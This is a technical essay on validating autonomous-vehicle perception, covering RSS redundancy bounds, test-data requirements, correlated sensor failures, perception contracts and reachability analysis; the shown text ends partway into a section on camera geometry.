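Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge perception by the decisions it leads to, with one standard for comfort and another for safety.

The comfort standard borrows the phrase "probably approximately correct" from learning theory. It assumes a function Q that scores how good each possible action is in a given scene. The planner picks the action with the highest score in the perceived scene. The standard then compares that action with the best one for the true scene, scoring both on the true scene:

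> With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen action scores no more than ε below the best action.

"Approximately" refers to ε (epsilon), the loss of quality that the developer accepts, and "probably" refers to δ (delta), the accepted chance of a larger loss. A developer can set several pairs, for example allowing mild mistakes fairly often and gross ones very rarely. Under this standard, perception may be wrong about any number of objects if the resulting action is nearly as good. The paper proves that keeping measurement errors small is enough to meet the standard, but only if Q never changes sharply in response to a small change in the measurements. This is why the paper measures sideways position in lane widths.

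A perception error is safety-critical if it changes whether RSS classes the situation as dangerous. A safety-critical miss occurs when the true situation is dangerous but the perceived one is not, and a safety-critical ghost is the reverse. Both terms describe the whole situation, so the 10 per cent distance error produces a safety-critical miss even though perception detected the car. A ghost is dangerous mainly at high speed.

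The paper argues that ordinary measurement errors will rarely cause either, because a comfortable driving style keeps the car well away from the limits. This is plausible on a quiet road but doubtful in dense traffic, because 58.2 metres is already a longer gap than many drivers leave, and other cars will keep moving into it. A car that spends much of its time near the limit is exposed to small errors much more often.

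### How much data a direct test needs

The paper's target is a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour that a failure such as a sensing mistake leads to an accident that is the car's fault. That is a thousandth of the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers, and the paper compares it to the chance of a wing coming off an aircraft in flight. The average American drives less than 300 hours a year, and at 300 hours a year one such accident would be expected every 3.3 million years. The target is a choice, and the industry has not agreed on one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, still described "how safe is safe enough" as an unsettled question.

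A lemma in the 2017 paper generalises the problem of driving and counting crashes. If an event has an independent probability p, below 0.1, of occurring in each hour, the chance that 1/p hours pass without it is at least e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent. For very small p, the chance is close to 37 per cent, as in the earlier example of a million hours without a fatal crash.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, calculate how much testing is needed to show that the failure rate is below p per hour. For 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 3/p hours without a failure, which is three billion hours if p is 10⁻⁹. For 99.99 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 9.2/p hours.

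The recorded data must also be labelled, because testers can count a missed pedestrian only if someone has marked where the pedestrian was. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that testing camera perception directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images in the best case, and that labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They assume a system ten times safer than human drivers, with perception errors allowed to account for half of the total risk. Their other assumptions are rough, but the cost estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for such a test to be affordable.

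### Two out of three

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using redundancy to avoid this test. They divide perception into three subsystems that engineers build separately with different technologies. Each subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The car then misses a real danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and brakes for a nonexistent one only if at least two report it.

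How often two subsystems fail together depends on how independent they are. The paper expresses this with a number c:

> P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If failures coincide only by chance, c is 1. Suppose each subsystem has at most a probability p of missing a danger and at most a probability p of reporting a ghost. There are three pairs of subsystems, so the chance that some pair misses the same danger is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the total chance of a safety-critical error is at most 6cp².

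With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Because the bound depends on the square of p, each subsystem only has to fail less than once in 100,000 hours, and testing that takes hundreds of thousands of hours instead of billions.

But a few shared failures remove most of the benefit. Suppose that 1 per cent of one subsystem's failures coincide with failures of another. The chance that both fail is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ if they failed independently. So c is 1,000 and the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times the target. In general, if a fraction s of failures is shared, c is s/p and the bound becomes 6sp. The bound then falls only in proportion to p, so making every subsystem ten times more reliable lowers it only tenfold.

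| Share of failures in common | c | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (pure chance) | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The bound stays at 10⁻⁹ only if the subsystems share no more than about one failure in 60,000. If they share half of their failures, the bound is worse than the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that a single subsystem achieves for misses and ghosts together.

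Measuring c directly is infeasible at these rates. In 100,000 hours of test data, a tester expects about one miss from each subsystem, too few to estimate how often they coincide. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 60,000 misses is shared, the tester would have to collect 180,000 misses from one subsystem and find that the others had worked every time. At one miss per 100,000 hours, that would take 18 billion hours, compared with three billion to test the combined system directly.

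Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for two subsystems in general. Even if the true correlation between the subsystems' failures is zero, proving that it is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test. They also show that two independent subsystems reduce the requirement from 1.5 trillion images to about 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

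Testers can still look for overlap among milder errors, which are frequent enough to count. If these errors coincide, the assumption of independence is probably wrong. Otherwise it is more credible, though the rare severe failures may have different causes.

### Whether different sensors fail together

Since data cannot settle the value of c, the argument that it is small rests on physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Cameras and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but the paper argues that the camera misses objects while the lidar reports ghosts, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. The bound counts misses and ghosts separately, so a camera miss and a lidar ghost do not count as a shared failure. In heavy fog,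 the affected subsystems would also report that driving fast is dangerous, so the car would slow down and a needless stop would do less harm.

This is a good reason to expect c to be far lower than it would be for three cameras, but not to expect it to be near 1. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists the known faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause, and several causes affect more than one sensor. Fog scatters laser pulses as well as ordinary light, which reduces the range of both lidar and cameras, so both can miss objects. Rain, snow, condensation and dirt on the sensor covers can degrade all three.

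Some of their entries fit the Mobileye argument better. Airborne dust reduces contrast for a camera but creates false points for lidar and clutter for radar. But the lidar and radar might still detect objects that aren't there at the same time and outvote the camera.

The object itself can be the common cause of lidar and camera errors. Dark materials may reflect too little laser light for a lidar to detect, and cameras have difficulty with dark clothing at night. A pedestrian in a black coat on an unlit road is therefore hard for both sensors to detect, though for different physical reasons.

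Neural networks may also fail together because they find the same examples difficult. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and simple photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same examples. When failures are rare, this correlation is almost equal to the shared fraction s.

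Networks trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced them to between 0.57 and 0.66. Changing the network's design or its starting values made almost no difference. Mildly training networks to avoid each other's mistakes improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, but pushing the correlation below 0.3 cut average accuracy from over 91 per cent to about 72.

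Errors were less correlated when each network had a different view. When five networks looked at three-dimensional digits from different angles, a rough imitation of different sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25. This supports Mobileye's decision to separate subsystems by sensor, but the correlation is still thousands of times higher than one in 60,000. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that toy images are no substitute for data from real cameras, lidar and radar. Their networks also made mistakes on a large share of the images, and failures that happen once in 100,000 hours could be more or less correlated than everyday ones. Still, the experiments show that training networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

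### Mobileye's present method

Mobileye's current description of its safety methodology keeps the main idea but uses two subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with lidar and radar. *True Redundancy* explains that each subsystem builds a full model of the scene. In many other designs, each sensor contributes part of a single model. Weast argues that such designs are redundant but not independent, because the combined system needs all its sensors to work.

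Within each subsystem, Mobileye adds a second kind of redundancy by using different algorithms for the same task. For example, the camera subsystem detects vehicles both by recognizing their appearance in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras. If one algorithm misses a vehicle, the other may still detect it, but mud on the lenses could make both fail.

The methodology page gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, which is true only if c is 1. The 2017 paper allowed for a larger value. The assumption matters a great deal because the page uses the product to justify validating each subsystem separately, offline, against a much lower target. Two subsystems also cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If the car brakes whenever either one reports a danger, it misses fewer real objects, but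 ghosts from both subsystems add to the number of false alarms.

Voting also fails for questions with more than two answers, since three systems that estimate where the lane runs may give three different positions. In its slides, Mobileye instead proposes a primary system that estimates the lane, a guardian that checks the estimate, and a fallback that the car uses if the guardian rejects the estimate. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail, for example if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its estimate. The probability of a wrong result is therefore again proportional to the square of each system's failure rate, but Mobileye states that this requires the failures to be independent.

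Comparisons of such claims also depend on what counts as a failure. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that "inevitably leads to a crash". This is much narrower than the 2017 paper's safety-critical miss, so the same system would appear to run far longer between failures. Mobileye's definition also complicates its argument that perception errors are matters of plain fact, because even when a car was clearly there, whether missing it made a crash inevitable depends on what everyone did next.

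### From perception errors to crashes

A missed car does no harm if it is pulling away. Oboril and colleagues, who work at Intel and Mobileye, use this to calculate how many errors a system can afford. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error would cause a crash:

> crash rate = error rate × share of time in dangerous situations

They estimated the second factor from drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as potentially dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the following car was closing fast enough to reach it within five seconds. The share of situations that met this definition was 31 per cent at 80 to 100 km/h, 18 per cent at 100 to 130 km/h and 12 per cent above that. Weighted by how often people drive at each speed, the average is 19.9 per cent, so about one severe miss in five would lead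 to a crash.

Human drivers on these roads have a crash with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. The model gives the following budgets for severe misses. The last column applies the rule of three failure-free test periods:

| Average time between severe crashes | Severe misses allowed | Failure-free test hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours (roughly human) | 1 in 20,000 hours | 60,000 |
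| 1 million hours | 1 in 200,000 hours | 600,000 |
| 10 million hours | 1 in 2 million hours | 6 million |

These budgets are much less demanding than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A large company could test for human-level performance directly, without assuming anything about independence. Testing for performance a hundred times better than that would be much harder.

The researchers also used the model in the other direction, to predict crashes from measured errors. They ran a lidar detector called PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. It found about 90 per cent of objects but had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate error gave about 12 errors per hour and a predicted severe crash roughly every 25 minutes. Counting three events instead would raise the interval to more than two hours, which is still tens of thousands of times shorter than the human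 figure. The test covered only a single academic detector, and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently, though dense traffic or heavy rain could easily cause both. But even if every miss happened in a dangerous situation, the crash rate would be only five times higher, because the model already assumes that one in five does. A bigger uncertainty is whether a self-driving car would get into dangerous situations as often as the human drivers in the recordings.

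*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses similar motorway data, but in its model most overlooked hazards pass without a crash. The model moves between states such as normal driving, a correctly perceived hazard and an overlooked one. Hazards arise about every 18 seconds of normal driving and last about four seconds. The chance of an accident in 9,100 hours is almost 2 per cent if perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000, and about 8 per cent if it overlooks five in 10,000.

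These figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumption, which they could not take from data, that only about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 leads to an accident. Oboril and colleagues instead treat every severe miss in a dangerous situation as a crash. The true rate must lie between the two and depends on how long the miss lasts and how severe the hazard is. A budget from either model is therefore reliable only if the model defines hazards well.

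Popov and colleagues also tested the safety layer. If it let one or two in a million correctly perceived hazards turn into accidents, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours rose above 80 per cent, because at this rate of hazards the car meets more than a million of them in that time. The rules and the software that applies them therefore need their own very low limit on failures.

False alarms hardly affected the model's result, but it was calculated on the assumption that at most one in 100,000 would cause an accident. Oboril and colleagues give a physical reason for tolerating more false alarms than misses on motorways. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the car brake hard for one second causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. By contrast, the RSS redundancy bound sets the same limit for false alarms as for misses.

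### Requirements for distance, speed and misses

A single error rate gives perception engineers little guidance on what to improve. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives separate limits for measurement errors and misses. SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") is the part of vehicle safety that deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

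To study measurement errors, they simulated a car at 130 km/h approaching another travelling at 80 km/h. With their parameters, RSS requires a gap of 109.4 metres. They made the true gap shorter than the perceived one, had the front car brake, and recorded the difference between the cars' speeds at impact. This difference stayed within 50 km/h for position errors of up to 17 metres, and for errors of up to about 10 km/h in the front car's speed.

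A system that meets these limits can therefore still crash, with a speed difference of up to 50 km/h. This limit is generous, because Oboril and colleagues class anything above 30 km/h as likely to cause severe injuries. Under a 30 km/h limit, the same calculation would allow a position error of only about 6 metres. To preserve the RSS guarantee, the allowed error would have to be zero, unless the car adds a margin to its safe distance.

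For misses, Yu and colleagues set different limits by distance. They started from an acceptable accident rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and used motorway recordings to find how often a one-second miss at each distance would lead to a collision:

| Distance to the missed vehicle | Misses allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ |
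| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ |

The limit farthest from the car is about 300 times looser than the one nearest it. This suits real sensors, which detect nearby objects more reliably. Developers can also use the limits to see where improvement matters most. Tuning a detector to find more of the distant vehicles could raise its average score without making the car safer.

They then tried to divide the 25–50 metre limit between a camera detector and a lidar detector, whose outputs a tracking program combines. After adjusting the detectors' data to meet the derived limits, they reported that the tracker missed vehicles at a rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴. This rate does not meet the requirement, although they concluded that it did. The figure is more than 20 times the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ even before converting units, and it is a rate per frame, while the limit is per hour. At ten frames a second, it amounts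 to about five missed frames every hour.

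## Stating what perception must deliver

A limit such as one severe miss per 200,000 hours sets how rare failures must be. To prove safety, engineers must also know how far perception's output may be from the truth in each situation. The specification for ordinary software contains this kind of information, but learned perception has no specification in the usual sense.

### Why a detector has no ordinary specification

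A specification defines the correct output for every input. A sorting program's specification takes one line, "output the same numbers in ascending order", and an engineer can prove that the code meets it. A pedestrian detector's specification could be "report a pedestrian if the image contains one", but a proof would need a mathematical definition of the images that contain one. LaneNet, a widely used lane-detection network, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, so each image is a list of 393,216 numbers. No known formula separates the lists that show a person in a raincoat from those that show a postbox.

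Researchers who verify neural networks often prove a weaker property, local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image do not change the output. But a network that misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly altered copy still counts as robust. Proofs that include the camera and the controller have also been limited to tiny images. Hsieh, Li and colleagues wrote in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022) that the largest images they knew of in such proofs were black-and-white and 16 by 16 pixels.

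Hsieh and colleagues point out that a lane is hard to define in pixels, but the requirement that a car stay in its lane is simple and exact. Engineers can therefore work backwards from the requirement to calculate which perception outputs would make the controller break it. A perception contract records the result as a relation between the car's true state and perception's outputs, without referring to pixels.

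### Conformance and correctness

Let x be the true state, such as the car's position and heading, and let c stand for conditions such as light and weather. Perception's output is h(x, c). The controller g turns an output into a command, and f gives the next state that results from the current state and the command. S is a set of safe states that the car must not leave. The contract M gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of permitted outputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions that M has to meet, which in this notation are:

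> **Conformance:** h(x, c) is in M(x), for every x in S and every c in the stated range.
>
> **Correctness:** f(x, g(y)) is in S, for every x in S and every y in M(x).

Conformance means that the real perception system always produces a permitted output. Correctness means that the controller keeps the car safe whichever permitted output it receives. If both hold, a car that starts in S never leaves it. The first perception output is in M(x) by conformance, so the car's next state is in S by correctness, and the same argument applies at every later step.

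Loosening a contract makes one of the two conditions easier to meet and the other harder. Every perception system conforms to a contract that permits all outputs, but some of those outputs would cause the controller to steer the car off the road. A contract that permits only the exact truth is correct if the controller is safe with perfect perception, but no real network conforms to it. There may be no contract that meets both conditions for a given network, controller and range of weather.

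The correctness condition involves only the controller, the car's motion and M, not the perception network, so engineers can prove correctness with standard tools. The proof remains valid when they retrain the network, so they only have to recheck conformance.

### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car corrects its position in the lane at regular intervals. Its true offset from the centre is x, perception reports y, and the controller moves the car sideways by k times the reported offset, where k is between 0 and 1. Wind and bumps add a disturbance w of at most W in either direction:

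> next offset = x − ky + w

The car must stay within a distance R of the centre, and the perception error is at most e. In the worst case, the car is already at the edge, perception understates the offset by e, and the disturbance pushes the car outwards. The reported offset is then R − e, and the next offset is:

> R − k(R − e) + W

This must be no more than R, so ke + W can be at most kR. Dividing by k gives the contract:

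> e ≤ R − W/k

With R = 0.5 m, k = 0.3 and W = 0.05 m, the largest permissible error is 0.5 − 0.05/0.3, or about 0.33 m. If the perception system's reported offset is always within 33 cm of the true offset, this car stays within half a metre of the centre.

The permissible perception error depends on the rest of the system. If the disturbance could reach 15 cm, the permissible error would be zero. If the controller corrected 60 per cent of the reported offset at each step instead of 30, the permissible error would be 42 cm. Engineers who retune the steering must therefore derive the contract again.

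A single bound for all positions is also stricter than it has to be, because only a car at the edge needs it. The most permissive correct contract allows every output between (x − R + W)/k and (x + R − W)/k:

| True offset | Perception may understate it by | Perception may overstate it by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.92 m | 2.08 m |
| 0.50 m (the edge) | 0.33 m | 2.67 m |

At the centre, the contract permits an error of 1.5 metres in either direction. At the edge, it permits perception to overstate the offset by 2.67 metres. An error that large would make the car swerve across to the opposite edge and alarm the passengers, but the contract allows it because it covers only safety.

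### Deriving the bound from the safety requirement

For a real network and controller, the calculation needs software. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) derived contracts for a simulated electric vehicle that follows its lane using LaneNet. Perception outputs the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and a standard formula called the Stanley controller converts these into a steering angle.

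The researchers considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees from straight ahead. They divided these into a grid, with cells of 30 centimetres by 3 degrees in one version. For each cell, they generated at least 300 images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, and ran LaneNet on them.

Linear regression on the results estimated the centre of the network's outputs for each true state, which accounts for any consistent bias. An optimization program then searched for the unsafe output nearest to that centre, and the contract permits every output closer than that. Because the safety requirement sets the size of the permitted range, the contract is correct by construction. The researchers confirmed its correctness with CBMC, a program that checks C code.

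They then measured how many of LaneNet's outputs fell within the contract. In several cells of the finest grid, more than 90 per cent did. Surprisingly, some of the lowest percentages were for cars in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. The cause was the requirement that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. In the lane-keeping example, such a requirement would replace R in the formula with the car's current offset, and even perfect perception would then fail within 17 cm of the centre.

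### Learning a contract from counterexamples

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues solved this problem in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) by letting the error grow as long as it stays below a threshold. They also replaced the simple ranges with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on the true and reported values.

Their software builds a tree in rounds. In each round, a learning program proposes a tree that accepts all the recorded outputs known to be safe. A solver then searches for an output that the tree accepts but that would make the controller break the requirement. If it finds one, the learning program adds that output to its list of unsafe examples and proposes another tree. The process stops when the solver finds no more counterexamples. In some cases, the solver returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximation, and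 the researchers accepted the contract without strictly proving it.

One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of centre and heading slightly back towards it. Its first test adds the true offset and heading to the reported ones, which have the opposite sign, so the sum is zero if perception is exact. The contract rejects an output if the sum is 0.415 or more. If the sum is smaller, it applies further tests, which depend on whether the sum is at least 0.163. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

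They tried the method on two simulated vehicles:

| | Lane-keeping car | Crop-row robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | LaneNet | ResNet-18 |
| Speed | 2.5 to 3 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Recorded outputs | 24,144 | 7,733 |
| Regions in which every recorded output was safe | 30 | 14 |
| Regions with some unsafe outputs | 10 | 11 |
| Regions for which the method found a contract | 40 | 25 |

The last row is for trees that could use all the true and reported values separately. With fewer inputs or a stricter requirement, the method failed in some regions.

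In the ten regions, LaneNet had already produced outputs that would make the lane-keeping car's controller break the requirement, for example when the car was at the edge of the road with its camera facing away from the lane. The contracts for those regions accept only the safe outputs, so LaneNet does not conform to them.

Astorga and colleagues then checked the contracts on 800 new simulated drives of 20 seconds each, with the car at a constant speed. The contracts correctly classified 99.9 per cent of new outputs in regions where all the recorded outputs had been safe, and 80 to 89 per cent in the other regions. Rejecting a dangerous output also counts as correct, so a high score does not mean that perception conformed to the contract.

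A contract can reveal a perception failure that does no immediate harm. In one image, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and drifting towards the middle lane. LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the controller did not steer back to the right. At low speed the car still met the requirement, but at a higher speed it would not have. LaneNet's output violates a contract that covers the whole range of speeds, even when the car is moving slowly.

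### Finding the conditions in which a contract holds

Engineers can also fit the permitted range to perception's actual errors and then check whether it is safe, instead of deriving it from the requirement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Refining Perception Contracts* for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To land safely, the aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway.

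Their program samples positions and lighting conditions and fits a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of perception's outputs. It then computes every path the aircraft could take if perception's outputs stay within the contract. If some of those paths leave the corridor, the program divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes some lighting conditions and fits a new contract.

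The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With n independent samples and a probability δ of being wrong:

> true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

A tester needs about 34,500 samples to be 99.9 per cent confident that the true conformance rate is no more than one percentage point below the measured rate. Li and colleagues used 40,000. They aimed for 90 per cent conformance and measured 92.4 per cent after 12 rounds.

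The program removed conditions with very dim or very bright light, where perception worked poorly. It also removed some with nearly normal light, where perception failed because the sun's angle caused glare that hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles but with dimmer surroundings, perception worked well. An engineer who specified only "normal daylight" would have included the conditions with glare.

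In 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, the aircraft always stayed in the corridor. Under the conditions the program had removed, it left the corridor in eight landings out of ten. Similarly, a racing drone completed all 20 simulated flights safely under the remaining conditions and failed 19 of 20 under the removed ones.

These results support using the method to find dangerous conditions, but they do not prove that the landings are safe. The theorem requires every output to be within the contract, and about one in 13 sampled outputs was outside it. One of the 30 successful landings left the set of paths that the program had computed, though it stayed in the corridor. The evidence for safety is therefore mainly the 30 landings, and after 30 successes the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

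In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) developed a perception contract for stability, meaning that the vehicle returns to its intended course after a deviation. The contract uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling whenever the vehicle is outside a target region, the vehicle ends up in that region. A Lyapunov perception contract requires the number to fall for every output in M(x).

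In the lane-keeping example, the distance from the centre can serve as the Lyapunov function. It shrinks at every step whenever it exceeds e + W/k. If perception is never wrong by more than 10 cm, the car returns to within about 27 cm of the centre, wherever in the lane it starts.

The 2025 program starts with a wide range of conditions, fits a contract and checks whether the Lyapunov function always falls. If it doesn't, the program narrows the range towards a nominal condition and repeats the process. Li and colleagues applied it to aircraft landings, using simulated images with varied ambient light and sun angles, and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varied light and amounts of snow. In both cases, it found conditions in which the aircraft settles to within 3.6 metres of its planned path, provided that perception conforms to the contract.

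This lets engineers draw part of the boundary of an operational design domain from measurements. The boundary covers only the factors that were varied, two for each set of images, and others, such as a wet runway or a dirty lens, could matter just as much.

### Correctness is proved, conformance is only tested

None of these methods proves that a perception network conforms to its contract; they all test conformance on a limited number of images. Hsieh and colleagues write that a formal link between the network and the contract "remains well beyond available verification techniques". According to Astorga and colleagues, this is because nobody can describe the real environment and its sensors mathematically.

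Suppose a tester checks 100,000 independent frames and finds no violations of the contract. By the rule of three, the violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about one violation an hour. The formula in the landing study gives a much looser bound for this result, almost 0.4 per cent, or about 140 violations an hour. When a test finds no violations, the rule of three, or the exact calculation it approximates, is therefore the better choice.

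Consecutive frames are not independent, because a tenth of a second later the car is in almost the same place, in the same light. Suppose the 100,000 frames come from 500 stretches of 20 seconds, and perception either meets the contract or violates it for the whole of each stretch. The test then has only 500 independent samples, and up to 0.6 per cent of frames could violate the contract. That is about 216 frames an hour instead of one, and they would occur in unbroken runs.

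In the lane-keeping example, perception breaks the 33 cm contract if it understates the offset by 60 cm. If the car starts from the centre and meets the worst disturbance each time, it is 23 cm off centre after one such error, 39 cm after two and just over 50 cm after three. The car can recover after two errors, but the third takes it out of bounds.

One remedy is to count whole drives as samples. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use recorded drives to calculate error bounds that a new drive will satisfy from start to finish with a chosen probability. Dividing the permitted failure probability among the time steps is simpler, but 95 per cent confidence over 200 steps then requires 99.975 per cent at each step, which makes the bounds very wide. Geng and colleagues also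 tighten their bounds by letting them vary with the vehicle's state, since errors may be larger in some states, such as at high speed, when a camera image may blur. They tested the method on a simple benchmark in which a car must climb out of a valley, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car.

Their guarantee still assumes that new drives resemble the recorded ones. Li and colleagues accept the same limitation for their landing system, where the measured conformance no longer applies if conditions in use differ from those they sampled. Even a harmless change in sampling can alter the figure. The contract that contained 92.4 per cent of outputs in their original sample contained 98.6 per cent in the 30 simulated landings, because the aircraft spent its time in different positions. Hsieh and colleagues likewise warn against reading their scores as the probability that the vehicle is safe. *Towards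 Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate step that checks, where the system will operate, whether the model of perception used in the proof is still valid.

The developers of perception contracts argue that a bound they can test is still better than none. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist who worked on most of these studies, told Quanta Magazine that his team can give a statistical guarantee of whether, and how far, a network meets its bounds. Astorga and colleagues add that a contract gives engineers a definite requirement to test, including with images designed to break it. They say engineers can also monitor whether the contract holds in places where extra sensors measure the true state.

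This reply is convincing for development. A contract is needed to relate a detector's accuracy score to the safety proof. If the detector violates the contract, developers can also see which assumption failed. But the probability that the whole system is safe is only as well established as the figure for how reliably the detector meets the contract, and the published figures are far below what a car on public roads would need.

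### The distance from dense traffic

The lane-keeping car in these studies drove at about 10 km/h on simulated roads, and its contract covered two numbers. This line of work has come closest to traffic with a simulated cruise control that follows a single car. In that simulation, Miao and colleagues use a contract in reverse to infer the possible true states from perception's output. This prevented 33 of 45 safety violations, and they suggest that perception's imperfect conformance to the contract may explain the other 12.

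For one car ahead, a builder can write a contract for the RSS distance rule. It might require perception to always report the front car, overstate the gap by no more than 3 metres and overstate the front car's speed by no more than 1 m/s. In the earlier example at 25 m/s, the speed error can shorten the calculated safe distance by 3.2 metres. If perception meets the contract, a checker that adds both errors, 6.2 metres in total, to the calculated safe distance will never accept a gap that is too short. Even when perception is accurate, the car then begins its proper response at 64.4 metres instead of 58.2.

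The hardest requirement to meet in this contract is that perception always reports the car in front. The published contracts bound errors in a fixed set of numbers, so they cannot express a missed object or a detection of one that does not exist. A contract for traffic would have to specify which lists of detected objects are acceptable for each actual scene.

The number of possible scenes is another obstacle. Describing the position and velocity of twenty vehicles on a flat road takes 80 numbers. Dividing the range of each into eight intervals, as Hsieh and colleagues did with the car's offset, would give about 10⁷² cells, each needing its own images. RSS helps with correctness because it checks each vehicle separately. But conformance is harder to check one vehicle at a time, because a lorry can hide the motorcycle behind it, and whether perception detects one vehicle may depend on where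 all the others are.

Perception in traffic also depends on the past. A tracker like Autoware's may keep a vehicle in its output after the detector has lost it, so the same true scene can produce different outputs. A contract of the form M(x) depends only on the present state. Astorga and colleagues left contracts for sequences of images to future work.

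## Checking perception and control together

Closed-loop verification can account for perception failing to detect another car, which the published perception contracts cannot express. It combines perception, the controller and the vehicle's motion in one mathematical model and calculates which states the system can reach. The model treats a missed detection as one of perception's possible outputs, so the calculation includes what the controller does next.

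Reachability analysis determines whether the car can crash, and probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a crash is. Both need a description of what the perception system will output in each state, and most of the difficulty is in producing that description.

### Following every possible drive

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van and updates its braking 20 times a second. A simulation would follow one drive from one starting point. Reachability analysis instead starts from a small box of states, such as distances of 30 to 30.6 metres and speeds of 15 to 15.3 m/s, and calculates a new box that contains every state the car could be in at the next update. If the brakes can slow the car by anything from 0 to 8 m/s², the new box covers 29.2 to 29.9 metres and 14.6 to 15.3 m/s. The analysis then repeats this step. If the car stops in every case and no box includes a distance of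 zero, no drive from the starting box can end in a crash.

The program makes the boxes slightly too large, never too small, so a verdict of "safe" is reliable. A box that touches the van doesn't prove that the car would hit it, because the overlap may contain only states that no real drive reaches. Engineers can then cut the starting box into smaller pieces and repeat the check.

Without any information about perception, the boxes grow quickly. After one second, the example's box covers 14.7 to 19.4 metres and 7 to 15.3 m/s. This includes the case where the car has not braked and is about to run out of room. To keep the boxes small, the program has to compute which braking commands are possible at each distance. It can process the controller, the car's motion and the weights of the perception network, since these are formulas or lists of numbers. But it has no formula that gives the camera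 image for each state of the car.

### A camera made of geometry

One solution is to derive that formula from the laws of optics. In the simplest camera model, the pinhole camera, an object's width in the image is its real width multiplied by the focal length and divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a van 1.8 metres wide takes up 60 pixels at 30 metres and about 62 pixels at 29 metres.

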